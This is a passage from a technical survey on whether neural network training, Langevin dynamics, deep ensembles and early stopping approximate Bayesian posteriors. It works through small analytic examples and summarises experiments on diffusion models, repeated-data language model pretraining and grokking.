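In *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025) studied networks whose output doesn't change when all the weights grow by the same factor. They prove that if the noise is equally strong in every direction, the long-run distribution of the weights on a sphere of fixed radius minimises the expected loss minus temperature times entropy. In real networks, an unknown function of both the loss and the noise replaces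 the loss. A run can therefore reach a steady state that balances entropy against a measure of fit other than the log posterior.

They trained a small image classifier with 43,692 parameters for a million steps at each of many settings. The entropy of the long-run distribution changed with the learning rate and weight decay as their theory predicts, to within about 3%. This supports the idea that training reaches a steady state, but not the claim that the steady state is the posterior. They could not test directly whether the network minimised the full quantity, because they did not know the function that replaces the loss.

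*Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026) proves a similar result for a relative of Langevin dynamics. If the minibatch noise is stronger in some directions than in others, the sampler's long-run distribution is no longer the posterior.

Minibatch noise can also vanish. If a model fits every training example exactly, every example's gradient is zero, so every minibatch gradient is zero and the run stops moving. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) reports this collapse in networks without nonlinear layers. When the training labels contained no noise, the strength of the main pattern the network learned ended at a single value, as under plain gradient descent. With noisy labels, the distribution of that strength looked like one at a positive temperature throughout the experiment, though the paper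 suggests that it would eventually collapse too. Sadrtdinov and colleagues chose a narrow network partly to avoid this problem. Minibatch noise therefore can't be relied on to keep the runs apart when a model is large enough to fit its training data perfectly.

The noise may not be Gaussian either. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reviews evidence that gradient noise in deep networks often has heavy tails, so very large errors are more common than under a Gaussian. Heavy tails matter even for Langevin dynamics when it uses minibatches. *Theoretical guarantees for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (2026) compares Gaussian gradient errors with rare, large spikes of the same variance, for a Gaussian posterior. Both give the same long-run variance but different 2-Wasserstein distances from the posterior. With Gaussian errors, the distance shrinks in proportion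 to the step size, while in the worst case it shrinks only in proportion to the square root of the step size. In that case, making the steps 100 times smaller reduces the distance by a factor of 10 instead of 100.

### Finite steps

Even with constant Gaussian noise, the equation for Σ is exact only for very small steps. Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, calculate the correction. If one parameter has average curvature λ, the gradient noise at the optimum has variance d, and the curvature varies between minibatches with variance Γ, the long-run variance is

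αd / [λ(2 − αλ) − αΓ]

The Langevin approximation leaves out the term αλ inside the brackets. In the Gaussian example, the curvature is the same for every measurement, so Γ is zero. The approximation predicts a variance of 0.1 at a learning rate of 0.222, but the actual variance is 0.114. With minibatches of three, the learning rate predicted to give 0.1 rises to 0.667, and the actual variance rises to 0.159. Larger batches make the approximation worse here because each step has less noise, so the steps must be larger to reach the same temperature.

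The approximation can also miss an instability. With λ = 1, α = 0.5 and Γ = 3.5, it predicts a finite long-run variance of 2d, but the actual variance grows by at least 12.5% at every step.

Ignashin and colleagues find that the spread of the weights along nearly flat directions keeps growing in proportion to the number of steps throughout training. In their experiments on image and language models, the directions in which the weights stayed confined were clearly separated from those in which they kept drifting. If the starting weights already have the spread of the prior and the loss contains no penalty, drift in a direction that the data hardly constrain makes the distribution of weights wider than the posterior. Longer training can therefore worsen the approximation.

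Small steps are still necessary when Langevin noise is added to minibatch gradients. Mandt and colleagues show that, with a constant step size, this method generally overestimates the posterior covariance because the minibatch noise and the Langevin noise add up. In the Gaussian example, a step size of 0.01 on the summed loss gives a variance of 0.148 with one measurement per batch and 0.105 with all nine measurements at every step.

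### Slow crossings between minima

Noise lets a run leave the basin it started in, which plain gradient flow never does. Smith and Le show that, in the long run, Langevin dynamics at temperature 1 visits each basin in proportion to its posterior probability. In the earlier example with two likelihood peaks, half of the noiseless runs ended at each peak, although the posterior puts about 90% of its probability on one of them. Langevin dynamics would eventually bring these proportions into line with the posterior.

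The correction can take an extremely long time, because the typical time to cross a barrier grows exponentially with the barrier's height divided by the temperature. At temperature 1, a barrier of 10 nats slows crossings by a factor of roughly 22,000, and one of 20 nats by a factor of nearly 500 million. *Learning Rate Decay Can Exponentially Accelerate SGD for Global Optimization* (Ozgul, Herman and colleagues, 2026) describes the same exponential dependence for minibatch training, with the learning rate in place of the temperature. Halving the learning rate therefore roughly squares the slowdown.

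A run of realistic length may settle within one basin long before leaving it. The samples then correctly describe the uncertainty around one minimum, but the starting distribution still determines how many runs are in each basin. A stable loss doesn't rule out this problem, because the loss can be stable within every basin.

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) faced this difficulty in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, where they tested a theory of the posterior for a small network that learns to copy the previous symbol in a sequence. They trained one version with the optimiser Adam, but some runs ended in worse minima, and they reported only the runs that reached the best one. They note that Langevin sampling would weight the minima correctly without this selection, but only if it had enough time to move between them. On this small problem, the Langevin results mostly agreed with the theory,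 except near the point where the network's preferred solution changed and the samples fluctuated widely.

Runs can cross between basins much faster if they start with more noise. Ozgul and colleagues consider losses that, after a suitable rotation of the parameters, split into a sum of functions of a few parameters each. For some of these losses, finding the lowest minimum takes exponentially many steps in the number of parameters with any small fixed learning rate, but only polynomially many with a gradually decreasing rate. The early noisy phase spreads the runs over the basins, and each phase gives the next a good starting distribution. The proof assumes Gaussian noise and other technical conditions, and it covers finding the minimum. To sample the posterior instead, one would have to stop lowering the temperature at 1.

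Because runs cross between peaks slowly, the result also depends on whether the noise vanishes before or after the runs have mixed. In the two-peak example, letting the runs mix fully at temperature T gives odds of about 9^(1/T) to 1 in favour of the higher peak. These are 9 to 1 at temperature 1 and 81 to 1 at temperature 0.5, and as T falls to zero, all the probability moves to the higher peak, which is the MAP estimate. If we instead remove the noise first and then train forever, half of the runs stay at each peak, and the limit is a set of point masses weighted by the starting distribution.

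Ordinary minibatch training approaches the second limit as the learning rate α shrinks while the training time stays fixed. Ignashin and colleagues point out that the random part of each minibatch step is proportional to α, so its effect disappears as α goes to zero, leaving only gradient descent. Langevin noise is proportional to √α, which is just large enough for its effect to remain.

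## Overparameterised models and ensembles: when converged runs stay spread out

In the Gaussian example, all runs converge to the same point because the nine measurements determine the only parameter. An overparameterised model has more parameters than its data can determine, so the parameters can change in some directions without changing the training loss. If these directions are the same everywhere, as in a linear model, noiseless gradient descent never moves the parameters along them. Runs that start at different points along these directions therefore stay apart however long they train, and their remaining spread can exactly match the posterior's.

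### Two weights and one observation

Suppose a model has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and the only data are one exact observation of their sum, w₁ + w₂ = y. The weights have independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and variance 1, and every run starts at a draw from the prior. The loss is (w₁ + w₂ − y)²/2, so both components of the gradient equal w₁ + w₂ − y. Each step therefore changes both weights by the same amount. The sum moves towards y, and the difference w₁ − w₂ keeps its starting value.

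With y = 2, a run from (0, 0) converges to (1, 1), and a run from (1.5, −0.5) converges to (2, 0). The converged sum is 2 in every run, while the difference keeps its initial Gaussian distribution across runs, with mean 0 and variance 2.

The posterior is the same distribution. Under the prior, the sum and the difference are independent, so learning the sum exactly does not change the distribution of the difference. Every converged run is therefore an exact posterior sample, and stopping early would only leave the sum wrong. Lyle and colleagues relied on this property when they used converged runs to estimate the marginal likelihood.

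Wenger, Coker and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization*, give the general formula for linear models that fit their data exactly. A run that starts at w₀ converges to

X⁺y + Pw₀

Here X⁺y is the weight vector with the smallest norm that fits the data, and P keeps only the part of w₀ that has no effect on the training predictions. With 1,000 weights and ten independent observations, the weights keep their starting distribution in 990 directions.

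The remaining spread affects predictions for new inputs. In the two-weight model, the prediction for an input (x₁, x₂) is x₁w₁ + x₂w₂. All converged runs give the same prediction for the training input, (1, 1). Their predictions for (1, −1) are as spread out as under the prior, because the data contain no information about that input. Their predictions for (1, 0) have mean y/2 and variance 0.5, half the prior variance.

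All this requires the starting weights to be drawn from the prior. If the prior standard deviation is 1 but the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference has a variance of 0.02 instead of 2 throughout training, so no stopping time can correct it. As before, the loss must also have no weight penalty centred on zero.

### Noisy observations

Now suppose the observation of the sum has Gaussian noise with variance 1. When y = 2, the posterior for the sum becomes N(1.33, 0.67), and the posterior for the difference is still N(0, 2). Gradient descent behaves as before, so every converged run has a sum of exactly 2, even though the sum is still uncertain given the data.

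| Training time | Mean of sum | Variance of sum | Variance of difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.78 |
| 0.386 | 1.08 | 0.43 | 2 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1.73 | 0.04 | 2 | 1.10 |
| No stopping | 2 | 0 | 2 | ∞ |
| Posterior | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 | 0 |

The difference contributes nothing to the KL divergence at any time. Early stopping matters only for the sum, where the problem is the same as in the one-parameter example. Adding a million weights that don't affect the observation would not change the best stopping time.

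Noise also determines whether the spread between runs measures the error accurately. Wenger and colleagues prove that if the true weights come from the prior and the observations are exact, the variance between runs equals the expected squared error of their mean prediction at every training time and for every input. This holds even before convergence, when the implicit distribution is still wider than the posterior. In the two-weight model, the variance and the expected squared error are both 2s² for the sum, where s is the remaining fraction of the distance to the converged value.

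With noise of variance σ², the expected squared error becomes 2s² + (1 − s)²σ², but the spread between runs is still 2s² because every run fits the same noise in the observation. At convergence with σ² = 1, all the runs give the same sum, and its expected squared error is 1.

### Sample-then-optimise

Different runs can keep the right spread if each one fits slightly different data. The method is called sample-then-optimise, and Antorán, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling-Based Inference for Large Linear Models with Application to Linearised Laplace*, credit it to Papandreou and Yuille (2010). To get one posterior sample from a linear model with Gaussian noise:

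1. Draw parameters θ₀ from the prior.
2. Add fresh random noise to every target, with the same variance as the measurement noise.
3. Add a penalty to the loss that pulls the parameters towards θ₀ instead of towards zero, with the strength that matches the prior.
4. Train to convergence.

In the example with nine measurements that average 1 and a prior variance of 1, let ε be the average of the nine added noise values. It has a variance of 1/9. The run minimises

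(9/2)(θ − 1 − ε)² + (1/2)(θ − θ₀)²

and converges to

θ = 0.9 + 0.9ε + 0.1θ₀

The mean over many such runs is 0.9. The added noise contributes a variance of 0.81/9 = 0.09 and the random centre contributes 0.01, for a total of 0.1. The converged runs are therefore distributed exactly as the posterior, N(0.9, 0.1). Leaving out the noise would reduce the variance to 0.01, and centring the penalty on zero would reduce it to 0.09.

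So convergence alone does not remove the posterior spread. In ordinary training, the runs lose their spread because they all minimise the same loss, whereas here each run minimises its own loss, and the minima have the right spread.

Stopping early has no statistical benefit under this procedure. If each run starts at its θ₀ and follows gradient flow for time t, the distribution across runs has mean 0.9(1 − exp(−10t)) and variance 0.1 + 0.9exp(−20t). Langevin dynamics started from the prior gives the same formulas, and the match holds for every linear model with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior. Langevin dynamics adds new noise at every step, while sample-then-optimise draws all its randomness before training begins.

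Antorán and colleagues use an equivalent version, in which each run fits pure noise and they add the posterior mean afterwards. Noise is hard to fit from minibatches, because each minibatch gives a very different gradient. They therefore rewrite the loss, without changing its minimiser, so that the random values appear only in the penalty, whose exact gradient takes little compute. The rewritten loss always gives less noisy gradients at the start of training, but near convergence it does so only if the data determine the parameters weakly compared with the prior.

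They applied the method to image classifiers, including one with 11 million weights. A neural network is not linear in its weights, so they first replaced the trained network with a linear approximation around its final weights. For classification they also approximated the loss by a quadratic. The samples therefore describe the posterior of the approximation, which may differ from that of the original network. Each sample also needs its own optimisation run.

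### Learning the spread in one run

Wenger and colleagues train a distribution over the weights instead of training many networks. Their method, implicit bias variational inference, makes this distribution Gaussian with mean μ and covariance SSᵀ, and adjusts μ and S by gradient descent on the training loss averaged over the distribution. It omits the KL divergence from the prior, which standard variational inference adds to the loss.

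Leaving it out seems to invite collapse, since a point mass at any best-fitting set of weights minimises the average loss. But in an overparameterised model many wider distributions also minimise it, and the starting values determine which one gradient descent reaches. For squared error, the average loss is

‖y − Xμ‖²/2 + Tr(XSSᵀXᵀ)/2

up to a constant factor. The second term penalises spread only in directions that affect the training predictions. Gradient descent removes the spread in those directions and leaves the rest of S unchanged.

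Their first theorem covers linear regression with more weights than observations. If μ and S start at the prior's values and training reaches a minimum of the average loss, the result is the minimising distribution closest to the prior in 2-Wasserstein distance. The theorem also holds for minibatches and momentum. In the two-weight model with y = 2, the selected distribution has a squared distance of 3 from the prior, while a point mass at (1, 1) has a squared distance of 4. The KL divergence cannot be used to choose among the minimising distributions, because its value relative to the prior is infinite for every distribution with no spread in the sum of the weights.

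The selected distribution is also the distribution of independent runs that start from the prior and train to convergence. Under gradient flow, the two match throughout training, because μ and S follow the same equations as the mean and spread of qₜ. For a linear model, a single run that trains μ and S therefore gives the width of the implicit distribution, which an ordinary run cannot provide.

The second theorem covers binary classification. It assumes that the classes are separable, the support vectors span the training inputs, and training uses full-batch gradient descent with a small step size on an exponential loss. The spread disappears in the directions that the training inputs span and stays at its prior value in the others. However, the mean grows without limit in the direction of the largest margin, as in logistic regression. After rescaling the mean, Wenger and colleagues obtain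 the same 2-Wasserstein result. Without rescaling, the predictions become overconfident, so early stopping or some other correction is still needed.

Wenger and colleagues compared the method with an ordinary network, ensembles of five networks and several approximate Bayesian methods on four image datasets. They trained each model for 200 epochs and averaged results over five random seeds. In their own method, they gave a distribution only to the weights of the first and last layers and drew one set of weights per training step. The method added as little as about 10% to memory use, whereas an ensemble of five stores five networks.

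The ensembles had the lowest test error, while the new method's error was similar to the other methods'. The ensembles and the new method were both consistently among the best calibrated. Wenger and colleagues also tested the models on images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at maximum severity. Ensembles again made fewer errors, but the new method had better uncertainty scores on every dataset.

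Some of that advantage may come from temperature scaling, which uses validation data to choose one number that rescales a model's outputs. Wenger and colleagues applied it to their own method but do not describe applying it to the ensembles. An ordinary network with temperature scaling was also consistently well calibrated. The experiments measured prediction and calibration, so they do not show how close the learned distribution was to the posterior.

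### When the model is not linear

In a linear model, the starting value of an undetermined direction is still correct after training because the prior makes it independent of what the data reveal. This can fail even in a very small nonlinear model. Suppose the data determine the product of the two weights, w₁w₂ = y, instead of their sum. This is a network with one weight in each of two layers. Gradient flow on the loss (w₁w₂ − y)²/2 follows

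dw₁/dt = −(w₁w₂ − y)w₂,  dw₂/dt = −(w₁w₂ − y)w₁

Multiplying the first equation by w₁ and the second by w₂ gives equal right-hand sides. The squares of the two weights therefore change at the same rate, so their difference, w₁² − w₂², stays constant. Across runs initialised from the prior, this difference has a variance of 4 both at the start and at convergence.

The posterior variance of w₁² − w₂² depends on y. A large observed product makes large weights more likely, so their squares can differ more. For an exact observation, the variance is about 5.7 when y = 1 and about 13.9 when y = 3. The converged runs are less spread out than the posterior, and early stopping cannot correct this because w₁² − w₂² never changes during training.

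The error does not affect this model's predictions, which depend only on the product. Large networks also have many sets of weights that compute the same function. Comparing the predictions of converged runs with those of the posterior can therefore be more useful than comparing their weights.

### Infinitely wide networks

The distribution of a neural network's predictions can be calculated at every training time if the network is infinitely wide and its weights are suitably scaled. With this scaling, each weight in a very wide network moves only slightly during training, and in the limit of infinite width the outputs follow the same equations as those of a linear model.

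Two functions of pairs of inputs determine the result. K(x, x′) is the covariance between the network's outputs at x and x′ over random starts. Θ(x, x′), the neural tangent kernel, measures how much a gradient step on one input changes the output at the other. With one training input x₁ and target y, gradient flow on squared error gives

fₜ(x) = f₀(x) + [Θ(x, x₁)/Θ(x₁, x₁)] a (y − f₀(x₁))

where f₀ is the untrained network's output and a = 1 − exp(−Θ(x₁, x₁)t) is the fraction of the initial error that training has removed. The untrained outputs are jointly Gaussian in this limit, so fₜ(x) is Gaussian at every time.

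A posterior sample has almost the same formula. Matheron's rule, which Antorán and colleagues show is another form of sample-then-optimise, turns a draw from the prior into a draw from the posterior. For an exact observation it gives

f(x) = f₀(x) + [K(x, x₁)/K(x₁, x₁)] (y − f₀(x₁))

Converged runs are therefore exact posterior samples if Θ is proportional to K, which happens when training changes only the last layer. The two ratios usually differ when training changes every layer.

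For example, suppose a network has no bias terms and one infinitely wide hidden layer of rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Both layers have the same learning rate, and the training and test inputs have length 1 and are 60 degrees apart. With a common scaling that gives the untrained output a variance of 1, the ratio is 0.609 for K and 0.471 for Θ.

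| Distribution of the test prediction | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0 | 1 |
| All layers trained, half the initial error removed | 0.236y | 0.769 |
| All layers trained to convergence | 0.471y | 0.648 |
| Posterior, and last layer trained to convergence | 0.609y | 0.629 |

Here, training all the layers for longer brings both the mean and the variance closer to the posterior's, so early stopping would make the approximation worse. If the observation has noise with variance 1, the posterior mean falls to 0.304y and the posterior variance rises to 0.815. Stopping when a is about 0.65 gives the posterior mean, but a variance of 0.722. As in the Gaussian example, early stopping with noisy data can match the posterior's mean or its variance, but not both.

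### How often training finds each function

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested the agreement in networks of finite width. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 10,000 training images and squared error. They counted two trained networks as the same function if both gave the same labels to 100 test images, which can be labelled in 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) ways.

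They trained a million networks from random starts and counted how often each labelling appeared. For comparison, they drew a million labellings from the posterior of the corresponding infinitely wide network, which approximates the posterior of the finite one.

The trained networks and the posterior draws had 913 labellings in common, which accounted for 97.70% of the networks and 99.96% of the draws. A few tens of labellings made up 90% of the probability under either method, and the two methods' probabilities for the same labelling typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for the trained networks and 1.61% for the posterior draws.

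A factor of ten is a small error here because the average labelling has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. Training therefore finds the same tiny group of functions that the posterior favours, but doesn't reproduce their probabilities exactly. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the preference for functions that generalise well comes mainly from the randomly initialised network and less from the optimiser. They found similar correlations for convolutional networks on clothing images and for a recurrent network on film reviews.

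Most of these runs ended after the first epoch in which the network classified every training example correctly, which is usually before the loss reaches its minimum. In another test, with 100,000 networks and a different optimiser, Adagrad, training continued until the networks had gone 64 epochs without a training error. The agreement was similar, so it did not depend on stopping at the first error-free epoch.

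The experiment compared only labels, so a network that gives an image a 51% chance of being odd counts as the same function as one that gives it 99%. The results therefore show that training and the posterior favour similar classifications, but not that the trained networks represent uncertainty correctly. This matters for early stopping because further training can make a classifier more confident without changing its labels.

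Mingard and colleagues also drew ten million samples from the theory of infinitely wide networks trained by gradient flow. The samples' average error, 1.69%, was close to the other averages, but many fairly common labellings never appeared among them. The labellings that did appear accounted for only 77.5% of the posterior probability and 65.8% of the runs by ordinary stochastic gradient descent. In this experiment, real training was closer to the posterior than to the infinite-width theory of training. Mingard and colleagues suggest that the theory's infinitely small learning rate may explain the difference.

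### Deep ensembles as Bayesian approximations

The members of a deep ensemble are usually trained to convergence or close to it, so whether the ensemble approximates the posterior depends on the spread that remains after training. By the theorem of Wild and colleagues described earlier, if the minima of the loss are isolated points, the ensemble converges to point masses at those minima, in proportions that need not match the posterior's. The theorem does not cover models like the two-weight example, whose minima form a continuous line.

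*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) argues that ensembles perform exact Bayesian averaging, but with a prior learned from the data. Choosing the prior to maximise the marginal likelihood is called empirical Bayes. The paper considers the variational lower bound, which is the expected log-likelihood minus the KL divergence of q from the prior, and allows both q and the prior to be any distribution.

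Setting the prior equal to q makes the KL divergence zero, so the bound is highest when q puts all its probability on parameters that maximise the likelihood. These parameters all have the same likelihood, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative probabilities unchanged and the posterior equals the learned prior. An ensemble of networks that have reached the maximum likelihood meets these conditions. The proof requires the likelihood to have a maximum, but in separable classification there is none unless something limits the size of the weights.

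The proof is correct, but it places almost no restriction on the approximation. A single converged network also maximises the bound, so the result can't explain why an ensemble should be better than one network. In the Gaussian example, the point mass at 1 is the exact posterior for a prior that puts all its mass on 1. Its KL divergence from the posterior for the original prior, N(0, 1), is still infinite. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that a prior made of point masses is very strong.

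### Comparing ensembles with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, measured how close ensembles come to the posterior for a fixed prior. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) as the reference. HMC makes the rolling-ball moves described earlier, then accepts or rejects each one. Given enough time, its samples follow the exact posterior.

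The network was a 20-layer image classifier trained on 40,960 images from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten classes. Each HMC sample took 70,248 gradient calculations on the full training set. Izmailov and colleagues ran three separate chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240. The total computation was equivalent to more than 60 million epochs of ordinary training.

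They compared each method's averaged predictions with those of HMC using two measures. Agreement is the share of test images for which both methods rank the same class first. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities, averaged over the images, so a lower value means predictions closer to HMC's. The first row of the table compares one HMC chain with the other two.

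| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Variational inference with independent Gaussian weights | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| Langevin dynamics with minibatches | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 |
| The same with momentum and a cyclical learning rate | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 |

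An ensemble of ordinary training runs was therefore closer to the posterior's predictions than standard variational inference, which is designed to approximate the posterior, and about as close as basic Langevin dynamics. Measured by total variation, the ensemble closed about two thirds of the gap between a single network's agreement with the posterior and the HMC chains' agreement with each other. Averaging clearly matters, since a single network approximates the posterior's predictions poorly. The comparison does not show whether stopping the members earlier would have brought the ensemble closer.

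The HMC reference may capture the posterior's predictions well without having explored the whole posterior over the weights. By a standard diagnostic, one HMC chain varied nearly as much as all three together for about 91% of the predicted class probabilities, but for some individual weights the chains clearly covered different regions. Izmailov and colleagues also found that a single chain produced varied predictions, although it was very unlikely to jump between isolated minima. This suggests that the posterior contains large connected regions of good solutions, more like the line in the two-weight example than a set of separate points.

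Methods closer to the posterior did not predict better on corrupted versions of the test images. HMC's accuracy was 70.9%, about the same as a single ordinary network's 71.0% and well below the ensemble's 77.0%. Basic Langevin dynamics reached 78.8%, while the version closest to HMC on clean images reached 76.4%.

Undetermined directions may help explain this result. In the two-weight model, adding a small multiple of (1, −1) to the input (1, 1) changes each posterior sample's prediction by the same multiple of w₁ − w₂. The difference w₁ − w₂ depends only on that sample's draw from the prior. A smaller starting spread or a weight penalty would reduce these changes but also move the runs further from the posterior. Averaging many samples cancels the changes in a linear model, but doesn't necessarily do so in a nonlinear classifier.

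## Neural networks in which longer training harms or helps

Izmailov and colleagues compared fully trained networks with the posterior, so their results don't show when training should have ended. In the Gaussian example, the approximation improves up to a certain time and then steadily worsens. Some deep networks follow a similar pattern: their test error falls and then keeps rising. In others, the error rises but later falls again, and the network is best near the end of training.

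### Diffusion models generate well before they memorise

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. In training, the network learns to predict the random noise that was added to images. Its predictions give an estimate of the score, the direction in which the log probability of a noisy image rises fastest. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and follows the score in many small steps.

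When a diffusion model is trained on a finite set of images, the score that minimizes the training loss leads every sample back to one of those images, so a model that reached this minimum could only copy. Many models have enough parameters to reach it, yet in practice they usually produce new images. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, attribute much of the difference to when training ends.

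They trained networks with four million parameters on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. The generated images were best after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the training set. They counted a generated image as memorised if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. Memorised images began to appear after about 300 steps per training image, which is 300,000 steps for 1,000 images and 2.4 million for 8,000. The period in which stopping gives good, original images therefore gets longer as the training set grows. By these figures, that period disappears below about 330 images. With 32,768 images, the test loss was still close to the training loss after 11 million steps. Doubling the width of the network halved both the time to reach the best image quality and the time before memorised images appeared.

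The number of times a network has seen each image does not by itself determine when copying begins. With minibatches of 512, copying begins after the network has seen each image about 150,000 times, for any training set of at least 512 images. But Bonnaire and colleagues also trained networks on all their images at every step, so that after a given number of steps every network had seen each of its images equally often. Copying still began later with larger training sets.

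They explain the delay with a simpler network in which only the last layer learns, so that training splits into independent directions as in linear regression. The steep directions represent the broad structure of the data, and the time needed to learn them does not depend on the number of examples. Shallower directions represent the detail that distinguishes individual training examples. When the network has far more parameters than examples, the time needed to learn this detail is proportional to the number of examples. A single stopping time works well here because the useful directions are steeper than the harmful ones.

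### Overfitting that is harmful but late

Some regression models fit noisy training data exactly and still predict well, which statisticians call benign overfitting. Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models*, prove that diffusion models generally can't do this. Whatever the network's design, a diffusion model's errors on the training set and on the true distribution cannot both be small unless the number of training examples grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in which the data vary.

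A linear model shows how diffusion models differ from regression. Suppose images vary along some direction with variance 1, but the training set is too small to show any variation there. In regression, gradient descent leaves the weight along such a direction at its starting value. A diffusion model learns the wrong score along it. At a noise variance of 0.01, the correct score is about −x, where x is the noisy image's position along the direction, but the score that minimises the training loss is −100x, because the added noise is the only variation along that direction in the training data.

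Under gradient flow from zero, the multiplier of −x in this direction after training time t is 100[1 − exp(−0.0002t)]. It is about 1, the correct value, at time 50, but reaches 2 at time 100 and 63 at time 5,000. A direction in which the training images do have variance 1 learns 100 times as fast and is 86% of the way to its correct value by time 100. Training can therefore stop after the model has learned most of the real structure and before the error in the first direction grows large.

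Farghly and colleagues found the same pattern in image generators trained on part of CIFAR-10. When they trained the networks to convergence, the test error first fell and then rose with width. With early stopping, it no longer rose with width.

As with the deep image prior, training produces the useful result before it fits the data exactly. Both papers are strong evidence for early stopping, but not for its Bayesian interpretation. Their simplified models start with all trainable weights at zero, so they have no spread across random initializations, and neither paper measures the distance to a posterior.

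### Language models that reread their training text

Standard recipes for training language models assume that the model sees each piece of text once, so it has no repeated examples to overfit. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, estimate that each year the supply of web text grows by 3% while the computation spent on this training grows fourfold, so developers have more and more reason to repeat text.

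Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models of eight sizes on the same billion tokens. For the five largest, the loss on new text began to rise within 32 passes. The three smallest showed no clear rise after 64 passes. Each result comes from a separate run with its own learning-rate schedule, so the experiment tests how long a run should be planned to last, which is slightly different from testing when to stop a run midway. Yang and colleagues kept the learning rate constant and followed single runs on 100 million tokens. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) includes a much smaller test, on 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text.

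| Experiment | Distinct tokens | Parameters | Best number of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* | 7.4 million | 134 million and 336 million | 5.3 and 4.7 |
| Yang and colleagues | 100 million | 11 million to 680 million | 21 falling to 6 |
| Kim and colleagues, strong weight decay | 200 million | 150 million to 1.4 billion | 16 falling to 8 |
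| Chai and Xiong | 1 billion | 127 million to 2 billion | 15.3 falling to 3.6 |

Larger models need to stop training sooner when the amount of text is fixed. On the Korean text, training past the best point raised the larger model's loss from 4.89 nats per token to 7.61 by the 32nd pass, though this comes from a single run.

Chai and Xiong summarise the cost in one formula. Let R be the number of passes, N the number of parameters and U the number of distinct tokens. Compared with training on the same total amount of fresh text, repetition raised the loss by about 0.02z^1.07 bits per byte, where

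z = (R − 1)N/U

When a model reads 20 tokens per parameter in total, making four passes over the same text raises its loss by about 0.01 bits per byte compared with a single pass over distinct text, and making 16 passes raises it by about 0.29. Early stopping therefore matters when a model makes many passes and has few distinct tokens for each parameter. The kind of text also matters. When Chai and Xiong gave each model 2.5 distinct tokens per parameter, 12 passes were still better than one on general web text but clearly worse than one on computer code.

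These experiments used little or no weight decay, except for Kim and colleagues'. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that raising weight decay to ten times its usual strength reduced their estimate of the overfitting penalty by about 70%. Kim and colleagues found that the best weight decay for their largest models was more than 30 times the usual value. Strong weight decay, like a narrow Gaussian prior, therefore reduces the need for early stopping. Some early stopping was still needed, since the best number of passes was only 8 or 16.

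Gradient noise also seems to help. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that smaller batches than usual work best for repeated text, and suggests that their gradient noise limits overfitting. The training task also matters. In *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025), models trained mostly to predict the next token did not overfit with four repetitions but clearly did with 128, and training more on filling in masked text prevented this. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points to a likely reason: a model that learns to restore corrupted text sees a differently corrupted version on each pass.

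### When the test error falls again

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, to do division modulo 97. In this arithmetic, numbers wrap around at 97 as hours do at 12. They trained the network on half of all possible questions and tested it on the rest. It answered nearly all the training questions correctly within 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the test questions stayed near chance until about step 100,000 and approached 100% only near step one million. They call this late improvement grokking.

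The validation loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, then fell again. This is an extreme case of epoch-wise double descent, in which the test error falls, rises and falls again during one run. Nakkiran and colleagues described double descent in deep networks in 2019, and Power and colleagues note that practitioners consider it unusual.

Prechelt's basic recipe would have kept the weights from around step 100, when the network had learned almost nothing that applied to new questions. With minibatches of 512, one pass through the training questions takes about nine steps, so the loss kept rising for roughly 11,000 passes, and a patience rule would have had to wait at least that long. Any rule that stops at the first rise assumes that the loss will not later fall below its first minimum, which the validation curve up to that point cannot confirm.

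A rule based on the variational lower bound would probably also stop training too early, because the estimated entropy can keep falling long after the network has fitted its training data.

Grokking may matter little in practice. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that it is mostly limited to small algorithmic datasets. *Omnigrok* (2022) produced weaker versions with handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but only in an unusual setup, and almost eliminated grokking by constraining the overall size of the weights. Power and colleagues saw the long delay mainly when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalise. With more data, the training and validation curves stayed closer together. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, also found grokking in linear regression, Gaussian processes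 and Bayesian neural networks, so it does not require deep networks.

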